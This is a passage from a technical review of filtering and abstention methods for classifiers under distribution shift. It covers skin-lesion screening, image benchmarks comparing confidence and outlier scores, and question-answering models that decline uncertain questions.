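A more important omission is a comparison with the ResNet's own confidence. SAGE uses the confidence of its small built-in classifier, whose only input is the two-number code. The ResNet's largest softmax probability would take no extra computation and would reflect the errors of the network that the filter is supposed to protect. Without that baseline, the experiment can't show that a second network is worth training. It isn't obvious whether SAGE would beat the baseline, because *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that probability-based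 scores were best at detecting errors on familiar data, but that geometric scores did better for convolutional networks such as ResNets under stronger shifts. Schreyer acknowledges that the study didn't compare SAGE with state-of-the-art methods of estimating uncertainty.

Both image collections are also small and simple, with ten classes each and pictures at most 32 pixels wide. The alterations are artificial, and the experiment tests only one guarded network per data set. No one seems to have replicated the results independently.

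### A later test on photographs of skin

The dissertation does apply SAGE to images that differ naturally. Schreyer trained a filter on 9,013 images from HAM10000, a collection of magnified pictures of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. The filter screened inputs to a published network, also trained on HAM10000, that predicts whether a lesion is malignant. The test set combined 500 held-out HAM10000 images with 500 from each of three other collections: one from a hospital in Buenos Aires, one from a university clinic in Brazil, and one of smartphone photographs from Stanford.

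With a threshold of 0.2, the network's AUROC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones rose from 0.82 to 0.95 on this mixed set. The filter kept 83.9% of the training images, close to the 86% expected if the three measures were independent. It kept 87.2% of the HAM10000 test images and only 8.4% of the Stanford photographs, or about 42 out of 500.

Much of this improvement probably comes from the change in the mix of images. The filter rejected most images from the other collections, which raised HAM10000's share of the test images from a quarter to at least 37%. The network had trained on HAM10000 and may even have seen some of these test images, because Schreyer held them out only from the filter's training. The AUROC also rose separately for smartphone pictures, magnified pictures and every group of skin tones, with the largest rise for the darkest skin. But each of these groups still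 combines images from several sources.

The results for individual diseases are less favourable. Four kinds of cancer in the test set, including squamous cell carcinoma, were absent from HAM10000. The network could still classify them correctly, since it only had to label them malignant. A cut-off that kept 90% of the training images rejected, on average, 88% of the cases that the network missed among these cancers. However, at the slightly stricter threshold of 0.2, accuracy on the cases that passed was 3.6% lower than without a filter, so the filter must have rejected at least as large a share of the correct predictions as of the mistakes. For melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, which the training data did include, accuracy rose by 19.6%.

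Coverage was also unequal across skin tones. Among images of lesion types in the training data, three quarters of those showing the darkest skin scored 0.14 or less, so a threshold of 0.2 would reject more than three quarters of them. For the lightest skin, a quarter of the images scored 0.26 or more. Schreyer attributes much of this gap to the photographs rather than to skin tone. A ruler in the picture lowered the average score by 39% on light skin and by 75% on dark skin, perhaps because a bright ruler contrasts more with dark skin. Without the images that had rulers, camera flash, dense hair, visible background or faint lesions, the difference between the lightest and darkest groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

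Schreyer concedes that SAGE can wrongly remove images that the classifier would label correctly, because SAGE is trained without using the classifier. One proposed remedy is to train the filter on the classifier's predictions, so that its score indicates more uncertainty where the classifier is wrong. Each filter would then be specific to one classifier, and a user would need that classifier's predictions on labelled data.

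## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones the classifier gets wrong

A filter like SAGE works only if unfamiliar images tend to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Larger experiments have tested this link with more scores and more kinds of shift. For corrupted images of familiar classes, the classifier's own confidence mostly predicted its errors better than unfamiliarity did. Results for new classes were more mixed.

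### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how much a perfect detector would help. They used CIFAR-10, its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as familiar data, and paired each with nine shifted sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the classifier. This gave 27 shifted data sets and, with two network architectures, 54 tests. Because the researchers knew which images were shifted, they could simulate a filter that rejects all of those images and nothing else.

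The filter's recall is the share of the classifier's errors that it rejects, and its precision is the share of rejected images that the classifier had got wrong. For new classes the precision is always 1, because every answer on a new class is wrong. But the median recall over the 18 new-class tests was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the filter accepted more than 7% of the errors. These were errors on familiar images, which even a perfect detector has to accept. On altered and adversarial images, recall was lower still, and the classifier had been right about many of the rejected images.

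A network labelled 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when Guérin and colleagues raised the brightness by factors of 2, 3 and 4. The table applies the perfect filter to an equal mix of original and brightened images, so coverage is 50% in every row.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with it | Share of errors rejected | Correct answers lost per error removed |
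|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.1% | 93.7% | 76% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 74.5% | 93.7% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 65.8% | 93.7% | 91% | 0.6 |

Selective accuracy is the same in all three rows, but the rows differ greatly in when the filter is worth using. At a factor of 2, it is worth using only if rejecting an image is less than a fifth as bad as misclassifying one. At a factor of 4, rejecting an image can be up to about three fifths as bad.

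Recall also depends on how common the shifted images are. Suppose that one image in ten comes from a new class and that the classifier is 93.7% accurate on the rest. The perfect detector then rejects 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.063) = 64% of the errors. Shifted images are probably rarer in most uses than in these tests, so even a perfect detector would usually miss a larger share of the errors than it does in the tests.

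### Where unfamiliarity begins

It isn't obvious which rows of the table should count as out-of-distribution. The network still classifies four in five images correctly at a brightness factor of 2, and its accuracy falls steadily from there, with no natural boundary. Individual images don't always follow this trend. The network classified one cat correctly at all four brightness levels but misclassified one frog in the original photograph.

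A stricter definition of "out-of-distribution" doesn't help much. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work that found that even ordinary test images can almost never be produced by blending training images, so only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution. They also consider calling a set of images out-of-distribution when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous, but it applies to sets rather than single images, and whether a set qualifies depends on the classifier.

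Whether a class counts as new is also a matter of degree, as Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In some benchmarks, a photograph labelled "African bush elephant" counts as belonging to a new class for a classifier that has learned "African elephant". They therefore graded the images of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes come, into eight levels of difference in content and eight in style.

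For most of the detectors tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest difference in content to the largest. The same detector can therefore look poor or excellent depending on which new classes a benchmark includes. Style had a smaller and less consistent effect. A greater difference in style made new classes slightly harder for almost every method to detect among the ImageNet-21K images, but easier for many methods among generated images with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs.

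AURC avoids this problem, because it depends on whether each answer is right and not on where the familiar ends.

### Softmax and Mahalanobis distance in FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC in a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare 13 scores from four research fields that had largely tested their methods separately. The benchmark covers unaltered images, the standard corruptions, new classes, and images from new sites (discussed in the next section). The researchers tested most scores on small convolutional networks and on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. They tested Mahalanobis distance only on the ViT, which was pretrained on ImageNet.

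The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the ViT, so lower is better. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data | Test images | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unaltered | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | with TinyImageNet as new classes | 208 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10 | with house numbers as new classes | 404 | 410 |
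| CIFAR-100 | unaltered | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | with TinyImageNet as new classes | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 | with house numbers as new classes | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers | with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Softmax does better than Mahalanobis distance in all four rows without new classes, but Mahalanobis distance does better in four of the six rows with new classes. The two exceptions are odd because they involve house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. However, an image can look very different to a person without being far away in the network's features.

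The gaps in the new-class rows look smaller than they are, because no score could bring those values close to zero. If a fraction e of all answers is wrong, the lowest AURC that a perfect ranking can reach is approximately:

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

If half of the images come from new classes and the classifier is right on the rest, the minimum is 0.153, or 153 on the table's scale. Under these assumptions, for CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet, softmax is 55 above the minimum and Mahalanobis distance is 32 above it.

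However, the design of these tests favours Mahalanobis distance, because Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier had got wrong to focus on the new classes. A filter in use has to deal with those errors too, and the unaltered rows show that softmax ranks them better.

The same trade-off appears between two confidence scores. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, ranking by the largest logit instead of the largest probability lowered AURC from 321 to 270 when TinyImageNet supplied the new classes, but raised it from 289 to 312 on corrupted images. Softmax removes information about the overall size of the logits, and that information seems to help with new classes but hurt elsewhere.

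Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published score they tested beat softmax across the whole range of shifts. The tested methods included three that train the network to produce a confidence score.

They also found that many earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of a rounding error. These probabilities are usually stored as 32-bit numbers, which round any probability within a few hundred-millionths of 1 to exactly 1. All such images then tie for the highest confidence, whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the images and raised AURC from 0.95 to 3.48, so Mahalanobis distance, at 1.48, would have appeared better. Gogulapati averages the risk over every possible order of the tied inputs, which makes the result reproducible but can't restore the lost ranking. Storing the logits and probabilities as 64-bit numbers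 removes nearly all the ties.

### Margins and nearest neighbours on ImageNet

Liang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with four larger networks that other researchers had trained. They added corrupted images from ImageNet-C, at the middle severity level, and photographs from OpenImage-O, whose classes ImageNet doesn't include. The next table shows the results for EVA, the most accurate of the four at 88.8%, on the same scale as before.

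| Score | ImageNet alone | With corrupted images | With new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between top two logits | 23.9 | 47.7 | 117 |
| Largest softmax probability | 33.8 | 59.3 | 126 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 45.8 | 67.8 | 108 |
| Energy | 69.0 | 111 | 181 |
| ViM | 83.1 | 104 | 134 |

Adding corrupted images leaves the top three in the same order. Adding new classes moves nearest-neighbour distance from third place to first. This fits the pattern in FD-Shifts, but it doesn't hold for the other networks:

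| Network, with new classes added | Margin | Softmax | Largest logit | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 117 | 126 | 149 | 108 | 134 |
| ConvNext | 118 | 114 | 132 | 120 | 145 |
| ResNext | 128 | 129 | 119 | 135 | 136 |
| VOLO | 133 | 127 | 138 | 137 | 211 |

For new classes, nearest-neighbour distance is the best score on only one of the four networks, EVA, and at least one confidence score beats it on each of the others. For corrupted images, both the margin and softmax beat nearest-neighbour distance on all four networks. There is therefore stronger evidence that confidence works better under corruption than that distance works better for new classes.

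The nearest-neighbour score in this test also differs from the usual one. It measures distance between logits instead of features, and it compares each image with a sample of about 5,000 familiar images instead of the full training set. Liang and colleagues found the score very sensitive to the number of neighbours and used the second-nearest neighbour because that worked best in their tests. A user without labelled shifted data couldn't choose the number this way.

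When the researchers combined all the images, the margin did much better than nearest-neighbour distance on EVA (54.3 against 71.6). But by the sizes they list, the combined set has 50,000 ordinary images, 950,000 corrupted ones and only 17,256 (1.7%) from new classes, so the result almost entirely reflects how the two methods do on corrupted images.

The full curve also hides a serious weakness of softmax at low coverage. With new classes added, the average selective risk on EVA over the strictest tenth of the curve was 13.1% for softmax, 1.2% for nearest-neighbour distance and 1.0% for the margin. Some of the network's highest softmax probabilities belonged to wrong answers. Someone who wants a few very safe answers would therefore do much better with the margin than with softmax, although their full-curve AURCs differ by less than 10%.

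### What a detection benchmark rewards

Many comparisons rank scores by how well they separate images of familiar classes from images of new ones. In *ImageNet-OOD*, researchers at Princeton built a cleaner set for this purpose, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. They took the images from ImageNet-21K to keep the same source as ImageNet, and spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the familiar ones. For example, they left out "frozen dessert" because ImageNet already contains ice cream.

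Much of the apparent progress in detection disappeared on this set. ViM's AUROC was 4.3 points higher than softmax's with OpenImage-O as the source of new classes, but the two were equal on the new set. Some of ViM's earlier advantage may therefore have come from detecting a different source of photographs rather than different objects.

The table shows how well the same scores separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The last two columns count every answer on a new class as an error.

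| Score | Finding new classes | Finding errors, ordinary images plus new classes | Finding errors, corrupted images plus new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 79.8% | 86.9% | 80.8% |
| Largest logit | 80.5% | 84.1% | 76.9% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 59.3% | 55.0% | 51.9% |

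The first four scores are almost equal at finding new classes, but softmax is clearly better at finding errors, especially when the familiar images are corrupted. Nearest-neighbour distance is barely better than chance. It did much better on EVA, so that result seems specific to one network and one way of computing the distance.

The largest logit scores 0.7 points higher than softmax in the first column and 2.8 points lower in the second. Both tests treat new-class images as the ones to reject, so the difference has to come from the familiar images. In a comparison of the rankings, the two scores placed new-class images almost identically. The largest logit gained its small advantage by ranking misclassified familiar images as safer. This improves the result on a test of new-class detection, which counts every familiar image as one to keep, but it makes a filter worse at raising accuracy.

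When Guérin and colleagues compared six real filters across their 54 tests, they similarly found that the filters ranked differently at detecting shifted images than at detecting errors. One filter, Outside-the-Box, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage did not appear in the results for detecting shifted images.

*ImageNet-OOD* uses a photograph of an ostrich to show how a harmless change can affect an outlier score. A network recognised the bird with almost 100% confidence, and three newer detectors rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed in, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and softmax still rated the picture as more familiar than 95% of the new-class images. Energy rated it as more familiar than only 84% of them, and ViM only 62%. A filter based on ViM would have to accept more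 than a third of the new-class images to keep this correct answer.

Some of this sensitivity does not depend on what a network has learned. The detectors were run on five untrained networks with random weights, for which no image should be more familiar than another. They still tended to rate heavily blurred images as unfamiliar and heavily noisy ones as familiar. (Reconstruction error, described earlier, tends to make the opposite mistake.) The detectors may do this because blur weakens a network's internal responses and noise strengthens them, even before training.

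### Why corruption and new classes favour different scores

A classifier mislabels a corrupted image of a familiar class when the corruption moves the image's features across the boundary between two classes. Unless the movement is large, the features end up close to the boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal, so a confidence score can detect the error. Corruption can also move the features away from the training data without bringing them near a boundary, and the prediction then stays correct. The features of an image from a new class may land anywhere, including places where one known class has a much higher logit than the others.

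The invented example below uses two features and the ape-and-bear classifier from earlier. Bears centre on (−3, 0) and apes on (3, 0), and the classifier predicts "ape" whenever the first feature is positive. Confidence is the distance from the decision boundary, and the outlier score is the distance to the nearer class centre.

| Image | Features | Confidence | Outlier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
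| Ape in odd lighting | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | ape, right |
| Badly blurred ape | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2.5 | bear, wrong |
| House number | (3, 6) | 3 | 6 | ape, wrong |
| Meerkat | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | ape, wrong |

A filter that rejects inputs with confidence below 1 removes only the blurred ape. A filter that rejects inputs with outlier scores above 5 removes only the house number. For the second filter to catch the blurred ape, its threshold would have to fall below 2.5, and it would then also reject the ape in odd lighting, which the classifier gets right. The meerkat passes both filters because its features match those of a typical ape.

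Liang and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation on their artificial problem with four Gaussian classes. When they moved every point at random by up to 0.5 in each direction, most of the errors stayed near the boundaries, and the margin remained the best score. When they moved the points by up to 2, more than the distance between neighbouring class centres, the classes mixed and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. They add that nobody is likely to deploy a classifier that performs so badly before filtering. Confidence should therefore be most useful for mild or moderate corruption, because severe corruption can produce errors with confidence as high as that of correct answers.

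Real networks can also give unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than chance. A confidence score can't recover the difference either, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

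### The case for outlier scores

Benchmark averages can understate how badly confidence fails on some inputs. Softmax probabilities compare the known classes only with one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they therefore need not measure whether the input belongs to any of those classes. A high probability may mean only that the other classes fit even worse, as when the digit classifier gave random noise a high-confidence label.

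In tests with new classes, confidence-based filters often let unfamiliar images through. Li and colleagues set four confidence scores to a stringency of 5% on 14 ImageNet networks, and on average more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images passed. Such images can arrive in large numbers if a camera breaks or an upload form accepts any kind of picture, and a confidence-based filter may let the classifier answer most of them.

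However, part of the criticism of confidence scores matters less when the goal is accuracy. Li and colleagues found that networks are also unsure about ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. Flagging these photographs is a mistake if the aim is to detect foreign images, because they come from the same source as the training data. But the network may well choose an object other than the labeled one, so rejecting the photograph could remove an error.

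An obvious compromise is to combine both kinds of score. The optimal rule for a mix of familiar and new classes has one term for each. In the invented example, a filter with both thresholds would reject the blurred ape and the house number but keep the ape in odd lighting. Heng and Soh's combination also did better than either of its parts.

Other combinations have been less successful. Liang and colleagues tested SIRC, which adjusts a softmax score with an outlier score and is meant for data that include new classes. The table gives AURC on the same scale as before.

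| Network | Softmax, corrupted images | SIRC, corrupted images | Softmax, new classes | SIRC, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 59.3 | 58.3 | 126 | 137 |
| ConvNext | 87.0 | 86.0 | 114 | 115 |
| ResNext | 103 | 99.9 | 129 | 131 |
| VOLO | 95.9 | 95.6 | 127 | 129 |

On all four networks, SIRC did slightly better than softmax on corrupted images and slightly worse with new classes, the opposite of what its purpose would suggest. ViM, another combined score, did worse than softmax in all of these comparisons.

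Li and colleagues tried the simplest combination, adding a normalised softmax score to a normalised Mahalanobis score. This improved the detection of texture photographs for some networks but gave no clear advantage on plants and animals or on the *ImageNet-OOD* images. Combining two scores helps only if they fail on different images, and both fail on the dogs that resembled cats.

Another approach keeps the outlier score but changes which inputs count as familiar. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest box around the training features of each class and rejects any image that falls outside it. In tests by Guérin and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class, which made the boxes much larger. When the researchers left these images out, average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and precision stayed at about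 0.68. The gain is small, but it requires only checking the classifier's answers on its own training data.

A more drastic remedy is to train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. This is not strictly filtering, because it changes the classifier. In a test by Li and colleagues, it made most new classes easier to detect but lowered accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

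### Larger and newer models

The benchmark results above come from networks published by 2023 and may differ for later ones. A better network can also improve results more than a better score. In FD-Shifts, replacing the convolutional network with the ViT lowered the AURC of softmax on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 93.0 to 9.77, while choosing softmax over Mahalanobis distance on the ViT changed the AURC by about 6.

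Li and colleagues examined whether scale solves the detection problem, using 54 models from nine families. For each model, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier on the model's features that learns from both familiar and foreign images, to indicate how well any score based on those features could do. Performance improved slowly with model size. Even with the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, the oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on *ImageNet-OOD*. The best practical score did worse than the oracle throughout.

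Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. On four ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average when the researchers used the foreign images to select the most useful feature directions. But on the network where they checked this, directions that suited one foreign set made others harder to detect, so a user would need to know what kind of foreign image to expect. These tests suggest that scale alone won't make outlier scores reliable, but they measured detection rather than selective accuracy, and they don't show whether confidence keeps its advantage under corruption on the largest models.

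*OODBench* (2026) describes how the field is gradually moving from detecting unseen classes towards detecting all kinds of failures, and notes that there is still little work on vision-language models.

*MOOD* (2026), which benchmarks detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, adds support for testing detectors against errors directly. It shows that a detector can remove some of the worst predictions even when it hardly detects the shift. On average, the detectors were close to chance at telling shifted materials from familiar ones. But when they were scored on how well they ranked the prediction errors, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than rejecting at random, every detector reported had a median above 0. Even the weakest, with an average of 0.14, beat random rejection in 69% of the settings.

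## Results on data from new places, styles and users

Blur and noise are convenient to study because researchers can add them to any picture. In everyday use, a classifier is more likely to receive pictures from a new camera site, drawings in a different style or questions from different users. Müller and colleagues tested filters on many shifts of this kind, using six public image collections already divided into domains. One contains photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another has pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations.

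For each task, the researchers trained a classifier on all but one of a collection's domains and tested it on the remaining one. The six collections have 32 domains in total, which gives 32 tasks. Nine classifiers per task and nine scores per classifier made 2,592 runs. Every filter had a stringency of 5%, measured on held-out images from the training domains.

All the test images came from the unfamiliar domain, so a filter could not raise accuracy by removing shifted images and keeping familiar ones. The table gives median results for two of the nine scores. Gains are in percentage points over the same classifier without a filter.

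| Collection | What changes | Gain, nearest neighbour | Coverage | Gain, softmax | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | style of picture | 11 | 66% | 7 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | style of picture | 8 | 82% | 8 | 84% |
| VLCS | source of photographs | 2 | 87% | 2 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife camera location | 32 | 37% | 4 | 85% |
| DomainNet | style of picture | 4 | 85% | 3 | 94% |
| SVIRO | model of car | 4 | 28% | 4 | 60% |

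Both filters raised median accuracy on all six collections, but the results varied widely within each one. On TerraIncognita, most of the gains with nearest-neighbour distance were between 12 and 51 points. Three other filters (Mahalanobis, Gaussian mixture and PCA) each lowered median accuracy on DomainNet by a point.

### Why one threshold cannot rank the scores

On TerraIncognita, filtering by nearest-neighbour distance raised accuracy by 32 points and filtering by softmax raised it by 4. These gains are not directly comparable, because the classifier answered only 37% of the images with nearest-neighbour distance and 85% with softmax, even though both thresholds reject 5% of familiar images.

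Suppose that the classifier gets 46% of the new images right without a filter. For every 100 images, the two filters then have these effects:

| | Nearest neighbour | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 28.9 | 42.5 |
| Wrong answers kept | 8.1 | 42.5 |
| Right answers lost | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers removed | 45.9 | 11.5 |
| Right answers lost per error removed | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The two filters discard correct answers at a similar rate, but the nearest-neighbour filter rejects about four times as many images. It is the better choice if rejecting an image is less than about 0.72 times as bad as misclassifying one. This compares only two settings, though, and a stricter softmax threshold might have been just as accurate at 37% coverage.

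On SVIRO, a set of computer-generated pictures of car interiors, softmax seems to do better than nearest-neighbour distance, with the same median gain at more than twice the coverage. However, filtered accuracy on SVIRO rarely rose above the in-distribution level, presumably because that level was close to 100%. Once a filter has removed nearly all the errors, a stricter threshold lowers coverage without adding to the gain, so the stricter filter looks worse even if it ranks inputs just as well.

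A fair comparison needs the full accuracy-coverage curve, which is the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk. Müller and colleagues compare these curves for ViM, the largest logit and the Gaussian mixture. At a stringency of 5% on TerraIncognita, ViM raised accuracy by 28 points at 41% coverage, and the largest logit raised it by 5 points at 85% coverage. On the full curves, neither was clearly ahead on TerraIncognita, and the largest logit was slightly ahead on PACS, so most of ViM's apparent advantage came from rejecting more images. The Gaussian mixture did worse than both.

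This comparison leaves out nearest-neighbour distance and softmax, so it doesn't show which of the two is better on new domains. Jaeger and colleagues used a benchmark that included images from new sites and found no score that beat softmax across the whole range of shifts.

### What a useful score should do to the curve

Müller and colleagues propose calling a filtering score admissible if, under any mild covariate shift, accuracy on the accepted inputs falls steadily as the threshold loosens.

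From this they derive that accuracy recovers fully if, below some strict threshold, the accepted shifted images cover the same range as the accepted familiar ones and the classifier is equally accurate on both. With an admissible score, the classifier is then at least as accurate on those shifted images as it is on familiar data overall, because the familiar images that pass a strict threshold are also the easiest to classify.

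For an ordinary ResNet, the curves for nearest-neighbour distance, ViM and the largest logit nearly always had the required shape, with accuracy rising as the filter got stricter. The Gaussian mixture's curve lacked this shape on some domains of VLCS, DomainNet and TerraIncognita. But no experiment can check every mild shift, and a perfect density score can fail, as in the earlier example where rare inputs were the easy ones. The criterion is also weak, since a curve can meet it even when accuracy rises too little to justify the lost coverage.

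### How often accuracy returns to its familiar level

With nearest-neighbour distance at a stringency of 5%, the median classifier's accuracy on accepted images matched its in-distribution accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, on 16 of the 32 domains, compared with 11 for softmax.

Recovery was less common than the count of 16 domains suggests. Ten of them are the car interiors, where coverage was between 5% and 56%. On four of the other six, the classifiers seem to have been about as accurate before filtering as they were on familiar data. PACS photographs, for example, were no harder than the artworks, cartoons and sketches used in training. On the remaining two, accuracy clearly recovered, rising by 12 points on PACS artworks at 66% coverage and by 34 points at one wildlife camera location at 31% coverage.

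In some of the failures, the filter hardly reacted to the shift. Of the photographs from LabelMe, one of the four sources in VLCS, 98% passed the nearest-neighbour filter, but accuracy on them was 27 points below the in-distribution level. No threshold on any of the scores closed that gap. On DomainNet's quick drawings, 78% passed and accuracy was 48 points too low. (Müller and colleagues also tried learning a threshold that aims for a given accuracy, which the next section covers.)

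### Adding unknown classes and robust training

The tasks so far contain only classes the classifier had learned. For 16 of the domains, the researchers added images of unknown classes, in shares from 5% to 25%. For example, they added sketches of alarm clocks and ambulances to the PACS sketches, and photographs of elephants and giraffes to the wildlife pictures.

The gain from filtering grew as the share of unknown classes rose, most for ViM and less for softmax and the largest logit. Nearest-neighbour distance showed the same trend as ViM, but its results varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

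Some of this growth would occur even if the filter were no better at finding errors among known objects. If a classifier gets 80% of known objects right and a quarter of the images show unknown ones, its accuracy without a filter is 60%. Removing only the images of unknown objects would raise it by 20 points. ViM and nearest-neighbour distance also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

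The unknown objects also came from different collections. Ordinary photographs of giraffes differ from wildlife camera pictures in much more than the animal, so a filter could reject them because of their source. This may partly explain ViM's advantage, as in the *ImageNet-OOD* tests.

Six of the nine classifiers used training methods meant to make a network robust to new domains. None of the six was consistently and significantly more accurate on accepted images than a ResNet with ordinary training. These methods also had little advantage without a filter, so the result doesn't show that filtering would cancel the benefit of a method that did improve robustness.

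### Questions from unfamiliar sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) compared outlier detection with error prediction on text. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions answered by picking out a phrase from a passage. Half of each test set came from SQuAD and half from one of five other sources, such as news articles or trivia. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, 18% to 48% of those from the other sources, and about 60% overall.

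A small separate model, a random forest, then selected which answers to give. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five largest softmax probabilities. In one version, the forest learned to predict whether the answer was right. In the other, it learned to predict whether the question came from SQuAD, which makes it an outlier detector. Both versions trained on SQuAD questions and on questions from one non-SQuAD source, which was never the non-SQuAD source used in the test.

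| What decides whether to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Largest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and a foreign source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

With the same features and training questions, the error predictor answered 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, while the outlier detector answered only 38%. Even a perfect outlier detector would have done worse. It would answer every SQuAD question and no others, which gives 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. Adding non-SQuAD questions at random until accuracy falls to 80% raises coverage to only about 51%. The basic problem with outlier detection is that it rejects non-SQuAD questions even though the model can answer many of them.

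But information about the source was still useful. When the model's top probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on foreign questions, so a single softmax threshold let through too many foreign errors. Passage length differs between sources, which probably helped the forest correct for this. Without passage length as a feature, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 52%. The forest's advantage over softmax nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from one source.

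Kamath and colleagues also added 2,000 questions from the known foreign source to BERT's training data. This raised softmax coverage at 80% accuracy to 51.8%, less than the error predictor achieved with the same questions and an unchanged BERT. When they had questions from the foreign source used in the test, retraining worked better.

### Tests on newer models

Filters for newer language models also work less well on unfamiliar data. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the language model Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a second copy of it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to judge the original's answers. On new TriviaQA questions, this filter had 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter that used the original model's confidence.

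The researchers then applied the judge, with the same thresholds, to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It answered 9.5% of them and was wrong on 43.0% of those. Giving no answers would have scored better under the test's scoring rule. The judge still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original model did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but the probabilities it had learned on TriviaQA overestimated how often answers would be right. Strict grading exaggerated the failure somewhat by counting some valid answers as errors. After a partial human review, the score was close to zero.

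The best confidence score can also change with the data. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to list the people, organisations and places named in company filings. The table shows how well two confidence scores separated the smallest model's correct entries from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Test data | Probability of the whole output | Probability of the name alone |
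|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| Financial news | 0.661 | 0.690 |
| Tweets | 0.626 | 0.721 |

This is probably because most of the output is brackets, labels and other formatting, which the model produces with near certainty whatever the text. A researcher who used familiar data to choose between the scores would have picked the one that works worse on news and tweets.

Zheng and colleagues also show that filtering can help only if the model gets some inputs right. On filings, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share with an error from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, the share fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score could be used to pick out a usefully large group of reliable sentences. The tweet result is an extreme case, because the model was trained on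 only about 1,000 sentences and the tweets weren't about finance.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for probes, small models that estimate confidence from a language model's internal features. The probes worked reasonably well on new data sets in the same subject area, but not consistently on new subjects, such as when probes trained on factual questions were applied to mathematics.

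Results on satellite images suggest that filtering by confidence can stop improving accuracy when the shift is severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models on images with increasing amounts of cloud and motion blur. As the shift became more severe, the accuracy gain from rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative.

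### When the average improves and a group loses

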